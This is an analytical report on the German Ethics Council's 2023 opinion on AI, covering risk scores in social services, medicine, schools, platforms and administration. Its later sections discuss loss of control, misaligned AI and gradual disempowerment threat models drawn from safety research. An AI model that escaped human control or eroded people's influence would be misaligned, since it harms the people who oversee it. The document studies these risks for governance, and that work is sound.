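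It is unclear how well the remedies would work. Some authorities in the United States attach a warning to the risk scores they use, but the Council knows of no findings on whether these warnings work (p. 315). Another idea is to require officials to justify their decision when they follow a recommendation, rather than when they depart from it. That would at least remove the incentive to agree, although officials under pressure could learn to write a standard justification.

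Because such changes are gradual, people may notice them too late. The Council warns that by then it may be very hard to change course, and that in the worst case society may have passed a "point of no return" (p. 182). It compares this to Hegel's dialectic of master and servant, in which the master comes to depend on the servant who does the work. Some will accuse those who warn early of exaggeration or hostility to technology, while others will accuse them of playing the danger down. The lack of firm evidence also leaves room for ideology, vested interests and speculation (p. 183).

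The Council later applies the same idea to how people see themselves. Someone who regularly delegates decisions might stop feeling like the author of their own life, and might even take less part in civic affairs. This passivity could pass "tipping points" before anyone was able to intervene effectively (p. 356). The Council recommends careful observation, with countermeasures once the risk has become more than a conceivable possibility. This advice doesn't fit the warning very well, because if the early signs are hard to detect and a tipping point can pass unnoticed, countermeasures that wait for clearer signs may come too late. The Council doesn't say how much evidence should be enough to justify them.

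### One case in full: risk scores in social services

When a youth welfare office receives a report that a child may be in danger at home, German law requires it to assess the risk together with the professionals who know the family, and to involve the parents and the child. The hardest decision is whether to take the child into care. The Deutscher Ethikrat sees this mainly as a conflict between two goods of the same child, protection from violence and the bonds formed within the family, rather than between parents and child (p. 309). The child is hurt if the office removes them needlessly or leaves them in danger.

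Risk-scoring software uses recorded facts about a family to calculate how likely neglect or abuse is. In 2023 Germany was still discussing and planning such systems for child protection, but some youth welfare offices already used a program called OK.JUS to document cases by fixed standards, which produced data that a scoring system could later use (p. 310).

The Council begins with the advantages of statistical forecasts of danger. According to the studies it cites, they are clearly more accurate than the largely intuitive assessments of professionals, even very experienced ones (pp. 308–309). It concludes that the helping professions must not ignore instruments that work better. The decisive measure is whether the people being helped gain more room to shape their lives.

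Experience abroad is mixed (pp. 310–311). In the Netherlands, researchers tested an instrument from California that combines ten indicators of future neglect with ten of future abuse, and found it remarkably accurate. But studies of a model from New Zealand and of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania found that faulty data made the forecasts imprecise, and in some respects plainly distorted and discriminatory. The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe planned to combine facts about parents such as unemployment, mental health, divorce and missed appointments with doctors or dentists. It put the system on hold after pilot phases, partly because of strong protests, though researchers continued to use it.

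If the score is accurate, the child benefits most. The office may recognise danger earlier, or leave at home a child whom a nervous caseworker would have removed. The caseworker gains a firmer basis for the decision, which will also be easier to defend in court.

The losses fall first on families with traits that are statistically associated with higher risk. Receiving social assistance, being a single parent or having had earlier contact with a child protection authority may raise the score, although without context these facts are weak evidence of how parents treat their child. The earlier contact may even have resulted from a prejudiced or malicious report (pp. 314–315). The software then reproduces old inequalities and prejudices in new decisions.

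Caseworkers can lose as well. They may adopt the score because they are short of time, are used to it, or want to protect themselves if the case goes to court. The legal protection is a gain for them, but it also gives them a reason not to contradict the score. The Council says that caseworkers then formally keep their power to decide, while the software's guidance undermines it in practice (p. 316).

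Standard forms and scores can also displace conversations between social workers and families, a loss that accuracy figures don't measure. Social workers normally find out what a family needs by talking with it, and in these conversations the family may also discover what it can do for itself. The Council considers this experience essential because even material help has little lasting effect without it (p. 317).

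The pattern is similar in probation services. Close supervision restricts a released offender's freedom, while loose supervision may put others at risk, so probation offices want to know how likely the person is to reoffend. COMPAS, a program used in several American states, combines 137 items to classify people as low, medium or high risk (p. 313). It more often overestimated the risk for Black people and underestimated it for white people (p. 303). Even an unbiased score could shift the purpose of probation from helping offenders return to society to protecting others from them (p. 315).

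The Council is most critical of an Austrian system that sorts job seekers by their chances of finding work and thereby affects what support they are offered (pp. 317–318). Employment officers may change the classification but must record and explain the change. The Council relies on a study by the Institute of Technology Assessment of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which found that the system reflects the goals of a restrictive fiscal policy. The Council considers the system "diametrically" opposed to a welfare system based on each person's needs (p. 318, translated).

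The Council still welcomes decision-support systems in public administration in principle, on two conditions. The responsible people must keep the final decision, and the purpose must be to expand human authorship, not merely to save money or staff (p. 328). The Austrian example shows that the first condition is weak, because officers there kept the final decision and the Council condemned the system anyway. The test therefore depends mostly on the second condition, which is harder to check because an authority can want both better decisions and lower costs.

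Several recommendations respond directly to the case (pp. 330–332):

- The more deeply a decision affects someone's legal position, the more critically officials must question standard categories and the more they must consider the individual case.
- Technical and organisational safeguards should make it harder to follow a recommendation blindly. The Council wants authorities to examine whether officials should have to justify following it.
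- Social services must keep professional standards such as working out the problem and the plan for help together with the person concerned.
- Interests in reducing danger or saving costs must not hollow out the legal duty to identify individual needs.
- The people affected must have effective rights to see the basis of a decision and to object.

The Council also calls for a public debate on whether some situations need a technical solution at all. This matters because officials who only compare one program with another will never ask that question.

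### Medicine

The Council sees the clearest gains in medicine. AI can help detect tumours earlier, widen the choice of treatments and relieve staff of monotonous work, giving them more time for patients. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures, which speeds up the search for vaccines and drugs, though laboratories and clinics must still test them (p. 197).

The recommendations reflect AI's benefits as well as its risks. According to the German Ethics Council's English summary, an application that careful studies have shown to be superior to conventional treatment must be available to all relevant groups of patients, and medical training should adopt it quickly. The Council also complains that some people interpret data protection rules so restrictively that they block useful applications. Not using a good machine can also reduce people's options, and the Council applies its authorship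 test to such cases more readily than its warnings might suggest.

The Council asks developers to present results in a way that reveals the danger of automation bias and prompts doctors to check whether a suggestion is plausible. Doctors needn't understand every internal process of their equipment, as long as suitable bodies can examine it. The standard is higher when a system proposes decisions with serious consequences for a patient's survival or basic quality of life. If nobody can explain and interpret how such a system basically works, the Council rules out its use (pp. 194–195).

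The Council's firmest limit is on replacing doctors. "Fully replacing doctors with AI systems would jeopardise patients' well-being", it writes, and even a severe staff shortage would not justify it. Patients in complex treatment need a person to deal with, who plans the treatment and takes responsibility for it. The more machines take over, the more explanation and support patients should receive. Hospitals must not use AI as a reason to cut staff or spend less time talking with patients.

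This argument rests partly on the value of a human relationship and partly on a prediction about well-being, which studies could in principle confirm or refute. The Council notes that psychotherapy apps have in some cases largely or completely replaced professionals, and it worries about the apps' quality, privacy and users' emotional attachment to them. It also grants that they may reach people who would otherwise get help too late or never. The Council doesn't demand a ban on the apps, so its rejection of full replacement is probably aimed more at a health system organised without doctors than at every individual use of a machine without one.

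### Schools

For schools, the Council starts from the idea that education means learning to act freely and for reasons, which is closely related to authorship. Schools should therefore choose tools for what they contribute to a pupil's judgement and personality, not because they have become available.

Software can adapt exercises to a pupil's pace and typical mistakes, and sometimes correct a teacher's subjective impression. A telepresence robot can let a sick child take part in lessons remotely. The Council finds such limited uses less problematic in principle if they demonstrably improve skills or social contact. The more of the teaching a system replaces, the more rigorously schools should examine it. Replacing teachers completely would contradict the Council's concept of education, and neither a teacher shortage nor poor training could justify it.

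The members were sceptical on the whole of software that analyses classroom audio or video to measure pupils' attention and emotions. They doubted that it does so accurately and without bias, and found the use of current technologies unjustifiable. They disagreed about whether to ban it. Some were open to future systems if scientific evidence shows a benefit for learning and the monitoring doesn't affect privacy or autonomy unacceptably. Others considered the consequences for privacy, autonomy and justice unacceptable in general and wanted a ban.

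Better technology could settle the dispute about accuracy but not this one, because even a perfectly accurate attention monitor would watch children all day, and the mere fear of observation may change how they behave (p. 360). Members who want a ban evidently think that no gain in learning could outweigh that, while the others first want to see how large the gain is.

### Public communication

Delegation has gone furthest on social media, where algorithms choose almost everything that users see. Users need some such selection to find their way through the material. But most platforms earn their money from advertising, so their owners want people to stay as long as possible, and sensational or upsetting content keeps them there. When Facebook changed its criteria to favour posts that provoke strong reactions, many political communications teams responded by adopting a harsher tone.

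Moderation, the removal or restriction of problematic posts, shows why the Council asks whose authorship is at stake. Human moderators, many of them in precarious jobs, must view executions and child abuse, often with only seconds for each decision. Algorithms can spare them much of this. But algorithms are worse at interpreting cultural context, and current legal incentives may lead platforms to delete lawful posts too. Automation may then protect moderators while restricting the people who wrote those posts.

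It is uncertain how much all this harms democracy. The German Ethics Council says that the data on false news, filter bubbles and echo chambers are sometimes unclear or contradictory, and that there is too little research on how well personalised political advertising works. It still considers harm plausible, and argues that the processes involved are too fundamental to democracy to ignore.

The Council makes ten recommendations for this field, beginning with the regulation of social media. Its most ambitious proposal, which it considers urgent and repeats in the third part of the opinion, is to set up independent public platforms for digital communication (p. 369). Nida-Rümelin asked the press whether society really wants to leave such important decisions about speech to private companies. A public platform would give users an alternative, but it would compete with companies whose main advantage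 is their existing users. The Council acknowledges this difficulty when it discusses Twitter and Mastodon, noting that people who switch lose part of what made the old platform useful (p. 368). It therefore also wants services to work together so that users can switch more easily.

### Public administration

The Council demands more of the state than of most other users because citizens cannot switch to another tax office or police force as they usually can with an app. It calls for binding, public criteria for software quality, documentation of the methods, staff who know the limits of their systems, and critical scrutiny of how authorities buy them (pp. 330–331).

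The Council does not reject predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crimes will occur or who may commit them. Most German systems forecast the places of crimes, chiefly burglaries, rather than the people who may commit them (pp. 320–321). The Council wants better protection to be carefully balanced against the risks to privacy and equality. In its view, a state could not prevent all crime while keeping to the rule of law (p. 332). It also argues from the idea of authorship that people should be able to obey the law because they see that it is right. If the state secured compliance everywhere by surveillance, they might stop feeling responsible for obeying (p. 327). The Council is stricter about monitoring everyone's telecommunications without specific suspicion, which it calls unacceptable under fundamental rights (p. 360).

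Simon illustrated the limits of forecasting with a person whom software rates as 99 per cent likely to commit a crime. Simon said we can never know whether that person belongs to the other one per cent. This is a good reason not to treat a forecast as a fact about somebody. It doesn't show that officials should forecast without software, because they can't know either, and the Council itself says their intuitions are often less accurate than software.

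### Can anyone weigh these gains and losses?

An obvious objection to the authorship test is that nobody can measure authorship the way a hospital can count the tumours its doctors miss. The Council also offers no method for weighing a doctor's lost skill against a patient's longer life. Two officials could therefore apply the test honestly to the same program and reach opposite conclusions.

The Council holds that the right amount of delegation depends on the context, the application and the people involved (p. 188), and it doesn't think a better formula would change this. In a footnote, it points out that a machine can do something "better" only by some criterion, and that people may disagree about the criterion (p. 181). Likewise, a police system can produce more false suspicions or overlook more offenders, and somebody must make a value judgement about which is worse before the developers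 choose their method (p. 349). A single score for authorship would depend on similar judgements but wouldn't show what they were.

The Council draws a further reason not to add up gains and losses from German law (p. 304). Courts do consider consequences, for example when they look for the mildest means that will achieve a goal. But the legal order is deontological, meaning that it is based on who has which rights and not simply on the greatest overall benefit. An authority may not cancel one person's claim to protection because many others would benefit. This argument is strong where rights are at stake, but it helps less with the slow losses of chapter 4, since no court is likely to find that a doctor's fading skill or an official's growing habit violates anyone's rights.

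The opinion gives some guidance on trade-offs. The Council says that more options for some people must not come at the expense of others, especially disadvantaged groups (p. 360). Taken literally, this would forbid a great deal, because the Council also observes that more options for one person often mean fewer for another. It makes more sense as a rule that gives priority to those who are worse off. A second rule makes the requirements stricter as the stakes rise. The German Ethics Council (2023) wants people to have access to the basis for machine decisions "especially in cases of greater intervention", and Simon said that the demands for transparency and fairness should also rise the harder a system is to avoid.

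Parts of the test can be measured. An authority can compare error rates between groups, count how often its staff depart from a recommendation, and test whether doctors can still diagnose without assistance. The Council asks for monitoring and prompt evaluation (pp. 329 and 348), but names no result that would oblige anyone to switch a system off. The test is therefore more useful for finding out what an authority or hospital has to justify than for deciding whether the justification is good enough. For example, the Council's members agreed on whose freedom was at stake in classroom monitoring but disagreed about whether to ban it.

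## Does the opinion deal with frontier AI and catastrophic risk?

The Council discusses frontier AI only in passing and hardly addresses catastrophic risk. It discusses GPT-3 and ChatGPT mainly to ask whether such programs understand what they write. Towards the end of the opinion, it considers two dangers that could affect a whole society: the failure of infrastructure and the misuse of technology. It sets aside the debate about machines that outgrow human control in one sentence and a footnote.

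### What the Council set aside

The German Ethics Council clarifies the field's terminology at the start of chapter 3. It notes that in recent years people have also used the terms "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Super-Intelligence", especially in connection with transhumanism and the singularity. The first usually means AI that matches humans in all areas, and the second means AI that far surpasses them. The Council then says, without giving a reason, that these terms will play no role in what follows (p. 117).

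In footnotes, the Council says transhumanists believe that digital technology allows people to overcome the limits of human existence. They want to use it to fulfil old dreams, for example by linking brain and computer to multiply intelligence, or by living on as a software copy of their brain. The Council describes the singularity as a possible future turning point after which AI could surpass human intelligence in every respect and go on developing itself without control.

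This describes loss of control. The Council calls the turning point possible, but neither argues against it nor estimates how likely it is. It only places the idea in the same discussion as copying one's brain. That treatment was already too narrow in 2023, because OpenAI, which made both of the Council's main examples of language models, had declared artificial general intelligence its goal years earlier. Even someone who expected OpenAI to fail could want to know what might happen as it tried.

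Taken literally, the Council's exclusion covers two English terms, not the subject they refer to. On the next page it discusses "allgemeine KI" (general AI). Researchers began to distinguish special from general AI in the 1950s, when they hoped that the computer, as a universal machine, would solve any task that can be written as a series of zeros and ones. They tried to build a "General Problem Solver", but it managed only problems of limited complexity. The vision of a general AI has nonetheless survived (p. 118). The Council then asks what would count as a general AI and whether a machine could ever be one, but not what a general AI might do to people.

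### Narrow, broad and strong AI

The Council settles on three definitions (p. 123):

- Narrow AI simulates human abilities in one domain, or uses methods such as machine learning to carry out specific tasks. Nearly all the applications in use at the time belonged here.
- Broad AI works beyond a single domain. The Council regards GPT-3 as an example of AI that is becoming broader, since it can write about anything but still takes in and puts out only language. Future systems might combine language with other cognitive or motor skills, for instance in an advanced robot.
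- Strong AI is the vision of an AI that would have mental states, insight and emotions, in addition to a possibly perfect simulation of human cognition.

The difference between narrow and broad AI is one of degree, whereas strong AI would mean a qualitative leap.

These definitions classify systems by how many fields they work in and whether they have a mind, but how dangerous a system is depends mainly on what it can do and what it has access to. A program that found and exploited weaknesses in power station software would be narrow AI however much damage it did, while a machine with human abilities and real feelings would be strong AI even if it never harmed anybody.

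On page 116, the Council describes strong AI as AI that resembles human beings or even surpasses human abilities, and notes that it inspires both worries and hopes. The definition on page 123 replaces surpassing human abilities with having mental states. But the worries were mostly about the abilities, since people who fear being outwitted by a machine don't usually care whether it has feelings. Under the Council's definitions, an AI that outperformed people at everything but had no inner life would count as very broad AI rather than strong AI.

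The Council remarks that people's views on how likely and how desirable strong AI is depend partly on how they conceive of it (p. 116). Under the Council's own definition, whether strong AI will come is a question about consciousness, so evidence about what machines can do has little bearing on that question.

German-speaking authors had already separated the two questions in 2015. The discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz*, by Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, has one section on general intelligence and superintelligence and another on artificial consciousness. They wrote it for a foundation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. One co-author was the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose work on consciousness the Council cites (p. 154).

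### "Far off", and in need of a robot

The Council judged that current systems were still far from generally intelligent behaviour "even functionally", that is, regardless of whether they understood anything. It held that such behaviour would also require installing the system in a physical humanoid robot (p. 122).

The Council discusses a robot because of its standard for broad or general AI. A system would have to simulate human competence almost perfectly in language and, at the same time, in all the other areas where people behave intelligently, such as coordinated movement in space (p. 121). By definition, a program without a body can't meet this standard. The Council adds that people would still disagree about a humanoid robot that moved perfectly, had human facial expressions and gestures, and simulated every human cognitive ability. Some would call it strong AI, while others would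 answer that a perfect simulation doesn't guarantee judgement, hopes or fears.

A comparison with the brain in chapter 2 suggests the same. The Council writes that artificial neural networks have so far been designed for fairly narrow tasks and remain much simpler than the brain (p. 105). Its example is SpiNNaker, a supercomputer that went into operation in 2018. SpiNNaker has over a million cores, each meant to imitate up to 256 nerve cells, for a total of roughly 0.3 per cent of the about 86 billion in a human brain. However, engineers designed SpiNNaker to simulate brains, and language models don't run on it, so the figure doesn't show what those models can do.

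Some of this is now outdated. By late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, which plan, use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves without needing a body. For example, they write and test software and work on mathematical problems over many steps.

On the other hand, no system performs almost perfectly in every area, so general intelligence in the Council's sense has not arrived. But that definition is of little use for judging risk, because a system can do a great deal of good or harm long before it meets the standard.

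The Council did warn, before describing the technology, that it could offer only a snapshot because the field was changing so fast (p. 93). Its expectation that software would surpass people in more and more fields has also held up much better than its judgement on page 122.

### Infrastructure and dependence

The Council's gravest warnings concern infrastructure. In chapter 4 it says that without the internet the world economy would not function, financial transactions would stop, international logistics chains would collapse, and public and private communication would break down (pp. 178–179). It later explains, under the heading of critical infrastructure, how such a failure could spread (pp. 366–369).

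Operators increasingly monitor power grids and other networks digitally and control them over the internet. The Council describes the internet as becoming a quasi-nervous system that joins these separate networks into one "mega-infrastructure". A hacker's attack or a technical fault can therefore reach much further than before. Where AI helps control the networks, operators also depend on programs that nobody fully understands and in which faults and attacks are harder to detect and prove. Electricity and the internet work so reliably in Western countries that people may stop noticing how much they depend on them.

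The Council then says that severe economic crises, technical system effects, "a collapse of the state order" and hacker attacks are not impossible (p. 368, translated). A lasting collapse of the state would be a catastrophe by almost any definition, but the Council is most naturally read as listing it among the possible causes of network failure. The sentence comes directly after the remark that infrastructure usually works and that disruptions pass, and hacker attacks and technical effects could also interrupt this normal operation. The wording doesn't quite rule out that the Council also thinks AI could bring a state down.

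The Council concludes mainly that there is a duty to prepare. People should at least be aware of their dependence, and strategies for digital blackouts should be developed. The Council recommends more resilient infrastructure, alternatives that users can easily switch to, and less reliance on a few systems or companies. In its discussion of human skills, it adds that societies must not become too vulnerable when technology temporarily fails (p. 357).

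This is good advice whatever causes the failure. A hospital that can work for a week without its network is better off after a storm, a criminal attack or an error by an AI system. But the Council doesn't work through any such event. It doesn't indicate how long a blackout might last or how many people might die, which is what separates a serious disruption from a catastrophe. The Council also sees danger in having too little digital technology, which made public offices, schools and parts of the health service vulnerable during the pandemic (pp. 366–367).

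### Misuse and dual use

The Council discusses misuse together with path dependence (pp. 369–372), starting with harmless examples. Plugs and sockets keep their shapes because changing them would be expensive, and people still type on a keyboard layout designed to stop the levers of mechanical typewriters from jamming. Misuse becomes hard to prevent for a similar reason. Once an expensive technology exists, people are tempted to exploit it fully, including for purposes nobody planned. During the pandemic, Germany chose a decentralised contact-tracing app so that the technology itself would prevent misuse, whereas in Singapore the police gained access to contact-tracing data for their investigations.

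The Council then turns to dual use. The term originally referred to technology with both civilian and military applications, but the Council uses it more broadly, for useful research or technology that can also help criminals or terrorists to harm society or the environment deliberately (p. 371). It cites its own 2014 opinion on biosecurity here but doesn't connect AI to mass harm. Its only concrete case of misuse in this passage is contact tracing, and it gives no example of somebody using AI to develop a pathogen or attack a power station.

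The Council says that foundational technologies such as machine learning have so many uses that it is increasingly hard to separate use from misuse (p. 372). This general remark fits frontier models well. The Council concludes that for technologies with large effects or wide distribution, planners must consider long-term consequences and dual-use potential from the start. They should also consider damage that spreads from one sector to another, although this is much harder to foresee.

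Developers who took this recommendation seriously would have to ask, before training a frontier model, whether it could help someone build a weapon. Of the opinion's recommendations, this one could probably do the most to prevent catastrophic misuse. It is unenforceable as written, however, because the Council doesn't say who should check the developers' answer or what should happen if the answer is yes.

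The Council also suggests open-source software where people need to verify the standards of particularly invasive technologies, for example programs that citizens must use in dealing with the state. This makes sense for public-sector software, which the Council evidently had in mind, but publishing a model with dangerous abilities could increase the risk, since anyone could then run it without the developer's safeguards.

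### Machines without supervision

A few legal passages in chapter 2 come closer to the idea of machines acting without human direction. The Council notes that German financial market law regulates algorithms that place bids on their own, partly to prevent a computer-triggered crash (p. 112). It also mentions competing companies whose pricing programs interact so that prices are no longer independent, although no human arranged this (p. 110). In both cases the harm comes from several programs interacting, even though each may be working as intended. The Council uses these cases only to illustrate how existing law deals with technology.

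The opinion also describes a debate, "so far theoretical", about machines that act so independently that it would seem unfair to hold their developers or users liable, which would leave the injured with nothing (p. 111, translated). One solution is to give the machine its own assets or insure it, so that there is money to pay for the damage. Liability can also affect how closely people supervise a machine. Someone who must pay for all damage has a reason to watch the machine carefully or restrict what it can do. But if the law attaches liability to the human decision, people may have an incentive to let the machine run by itself. The Council could have taken this shrewd observation about control further. The passage is about compensation, which assumes damage that someone can pay for.

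In chapters 2 to 4 and in the discussion of infrastructure and misuse, the Council does not mention weapons, catastrophe or existential risk. It mentions the military as an early supporter of AI research (p. 89) and when giving the original meaning of dual use. The Council generally uses "control" to mean that people supervise software and answer for it. It worries about people losing control over their own lives rather than over machines (p. 356).

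### The EU's list of systemic risks

The opinion's coverage can be checked item by item against a later European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts appointed by the European Commission completed in July 2025. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's chairs and vice-chairs say its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3.

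This chapter requires providers to always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Providers estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. If they judge the level unacceptable, they add safeguards and reassess until it is acceptable. They must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, gives examples including major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes.

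The experts wrote the code more than two years after the opinion, and for different readers. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models with systemic risk, not AI systems. A model is the trained network, such as GPT-4, and a system is a product built with it, such as a program for doctors. The Council examined systems in the places where people use them. Comparing the opinion with the list therefore shows what the opinion covers, but a gap isn't necessarily a fault.

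| Risk in the code | In the opinion | Where and how |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Touched | Terrorist misuse of technology in general, with a reference to biosecurity (p. 371) |
| Loss of control | Named, then set aside | Footnote on the singularity (p. 117) |
| Cyber offence | Touched | Hacker attacks on infrastructure (p. 368) |
| Harmful manipulation | Covered | Political advertising and manipulation (pp. 279–284), tailored messages (p. 107) |
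| Major accidents | Touched | Technical failures and digital blackouts (p. 368) |
| Threats to critical sectors | Covered | Critical infrastructure (pp. 366–369) |
| Harm to democratic processes | Covered | Chapter on public communication (pp. 251–297) |
| Risks to fundamental rights | Covered | Privacy, surveillance and discrimination, in all four fields |

I have counted weapons of mass destruction as touched only because of the reference to biosecurity. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the European Commission as being concerned that models could lower the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. The Council's discussion of dual use contains nothing so specific about what a model enables its users to do.

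On cyber offence, the Council warns that when hackers attack infrastructure, the opacity of AI systems makes the attack harder to notice. It doesn't consider in that discussion that AI might carry out the attack.

The Council has a lot to offer on only one of the code's four specified risks, manipulation. Besides political advertising, it describes the "hypernudge", in which software continually adapts the information a person sees and so steers them in a way they can hardly escape (pp. 184 and 352). The Council had social media platforms in mind, but the same basic concern applies to chatbots that persuade people in conversation.

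The footnote contains the idea of loss of control, but the Council doesn't return to it when it discusses infrastructure, misuse or human skills. Its warning about a point of no return concerns people gradually getting used to software, not software that people cannot stop.

The opinion deals well with risks from institutions' everyday use of AI, but poorly with risks from what a very capable model can do or help someone do.

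### Why did the Council leave these risks out?

The Council explains how it chose its topics but not why it left out general intelligence and superintelligence. It chose four fields where change is under way or imminent (pp. 106–107). It also says that it won't examine existing ethical guidelines and regulatory proposals in detail, because it wants to work at a different level, starting from the concepts human beings use to understand themselves (p. 114). Both statements help explain why no chapter deals with frontier models, but any further explanation is inference.

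The mandate does little to explain the opinion's focus. The law let the Council consider consequences for society as a whole, and parliament had asked for a broad ethical grounding, so the members were free to examine laboratories that train new models. The group itself had defined its subject by early 2021, when the programme for its public hearing described it as the social effects of digitalisation, with AI at the centre (Deutscher Ethikrat). A group that starts from the delegation of tasks will look at offices and hospitals before it looks at such laboratories.

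The opinion's date explains more, though mostly its tone. In its flyer for the opinion, the Deutscher Ethikrat calls ChatGPT's texts partly impressive and partly absurd, and jokes that its poetic abilities leave room for improvement. That was a common and reasonable impression in March 2023. But the date can't explain why the Council excluded superintelligence, because the footnote on the singularity shows that its members knew the idea. Mannino and colleagues had also argued in German, more than seven years earlier, that some risks should be taken very seriously even if they are improbable.

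The choice of existing applications has the best support, since the Council states it openly. It also matches Ulrike von Luxburg's advice at the hearing to concentrate on immediate problems. It is easy to defend as a way of dividing up the work, because the Council had few technical experts but could say something useful about child protection software that officials might soon be using. The weakness is that this criterion favours dangers that are already visible, so a council that waits until a technology has changed people's lives will take up a catastrophic risk late, possibly too late.

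The philosophical premises probably made the exclusion seem safe. In the press release (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), Nida-Rümelin stresses that AI applications cannot replace human intelligence, responsibility and evaluation. Someone who holds that machines have no intentions may see the fear that they could pursue their own aims against human beings as a confusion about words. The members disagreed about whether machines lack understanding in principle, but both sides held that current systems and those of the foreseeable future lack it (p. 121).

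The Council may also have disliked the association of these ideas with transhumanism, which it counts among the criticisms of the humanist view of human beings that it defends (p. 149). It introduces "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Super-Intelligence" as terms that transhumanists use, so it had a reason to avoid them whether or not the danger was real. No passage confirms this motive, but it would explain why the Council dismissed the terms without an argument.

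The premises don't justify the dismissal. The Council accepts that machines without intentions bring about changes in the world and handle demanding tasks flexibly (p. 137). It also accepts that AI systems can cause morally problematic results for which the systems bear no responsibility (p. 175). Neither statement limits how large such results could be.

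## Can the authorship test cover loss of control?

The Council left loss of control aside, but its test might still apply to some cases, depending largely on how people lose control. The test suits a society that gradually hands its decisions to machines, but is much less useful for a model that does something dangerous in the course of finishing a task. The arguments for and against extending the test are original analysis unless attributed to another author.

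### The case for extending it

In the Council's account, people who obey an authority keep their authorship only if they can take a position towards that authority. People who had lost control of AI systems could no longer do this, and would give way only because they had no alternative. On this reading, loss of control lies at the far end of a scale the Council already uses, so the test can be used to condemn it without adding a new value.

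The Council also recognizes that losses can occur without anyone intending them, through dependence, pressure to adapt and disappearing alternatives. At the end of chapter 4, it therefore asks for openness towards the people affected, clear responsibility, and monitoring for creeping dependence on AI systems so that people can correct it in time (p. 186). In the chapter on medicine, it adds that people should act early to counter any tendency for the use of technology to take on a life of its own (p. 190).

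Some writers on catastrophic risk describe loss of control in terms the Council could have used. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) starts from people's ability to think and decide as free agents. As AI improves, people hand over more decisions, until deciding for themselves would only make their lives worse. They must then choose between worse results and something like servitude. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes militaries and companies that become too dependent on automation to control it, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to regain control. The Council has the same worry about doctors, on a smaller scale.

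*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered if they lose effective influence over the direction of civilisation and also lose, for good, every realistic means of regaining it. They may still be numerous and prosperous. The Council has a concept for each half of this definition, since it asks whether authorship shrinks and warns of a point of no return (p. 182).

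The Council's focus on hospitals and public offices also makes some sense for gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, where AI enters society.

### Gradual disempowerment

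The most detailed account of such a process, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), came out almost two years after the opinion. It begins by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems need people to function. Consumers have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it a reason to educate them and some reason to listen to them, and even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order.

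This hold would weaken if AI did the work better or more cheaply. Companies that required close human supervision would lose business to companies that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. People would invest less in skills they expected machines to take over, which would make the machines more necessary. A state funded by taxes on AI profits might resemble a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and depends less on its citizens. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, but that limit would no longer apply if machines could keep such ideas in circulation.

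Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let the state restrain the economy, or culture restrain the state, can also carry harmful influence. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports everyone who has lost their job, these citizens depend on its payments instead of financing it, and it gains power over them.

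This could happen without any AI system plotting it. Each system could do what its owner asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. In the milder version, people stay wealthy but have less and less control over society. In the more extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so people can no longer afford basic necessities.

The historical evidence supports parts of this mechanism. The labour share shows that economies have depended on people, and rentier states show what can happen when a government depends on them less. Neither shows that AI will take over nearly all work, an assumption the rest of the argument needs.

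In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accuses this and similar scenarios of technological determinism. Jedlička objects that they include feedback that makes the risk worse but none that holds it back, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise, and provoke countermovements. Countries would adopt AI at different speeds, and the trend might branch or reverse. The expectation of very powerful AI could alone set off a major social conflict before the technology arrived, and Jedlička calls such a conflict a social singularity.

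This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the decline proceeds in the scenario, but it is less fair if it means that Kulveit and colleagues forgot about resistance. They explicitly ask whether people would notice and coordinate, they think it is still possible to intervene, and they argue that those who hold out are worse off for it. Conflict could also go badly for the people resisting, particularly if the state no longer needed human soldiers or police.

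*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response published online, guesses that this route is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people want. It also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might decide better and even increase their effective control. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, because the designers may work for companies or governments whose incentives lead them away from what most people want.

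Neither text compares the Council's opinion with gradual disempowerment, so this comparison is the report's own. Both the Council and Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss that results from convenience and ordinary decisions, and both expect people to keep formal authority after they lose real influence. The Council's caseworker keeps the power to decide but follows the score. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, politicians still pass laws but look to AI for advice on what the laws should be. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that usefully augments people from AI that displaces their influence, which is almost the same question the Council had tried to answer for its four fields.

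They disagree more about causes. The Council puts most weight on habit and misplaced trust, while Kulveit and colleagues emphasise competition. The Council does mention competition between companies and between states, but as the driver technological determinists usually cite (p. 166), and it finds determinism too simple. The Council would probably have sympathised with Jedlička.

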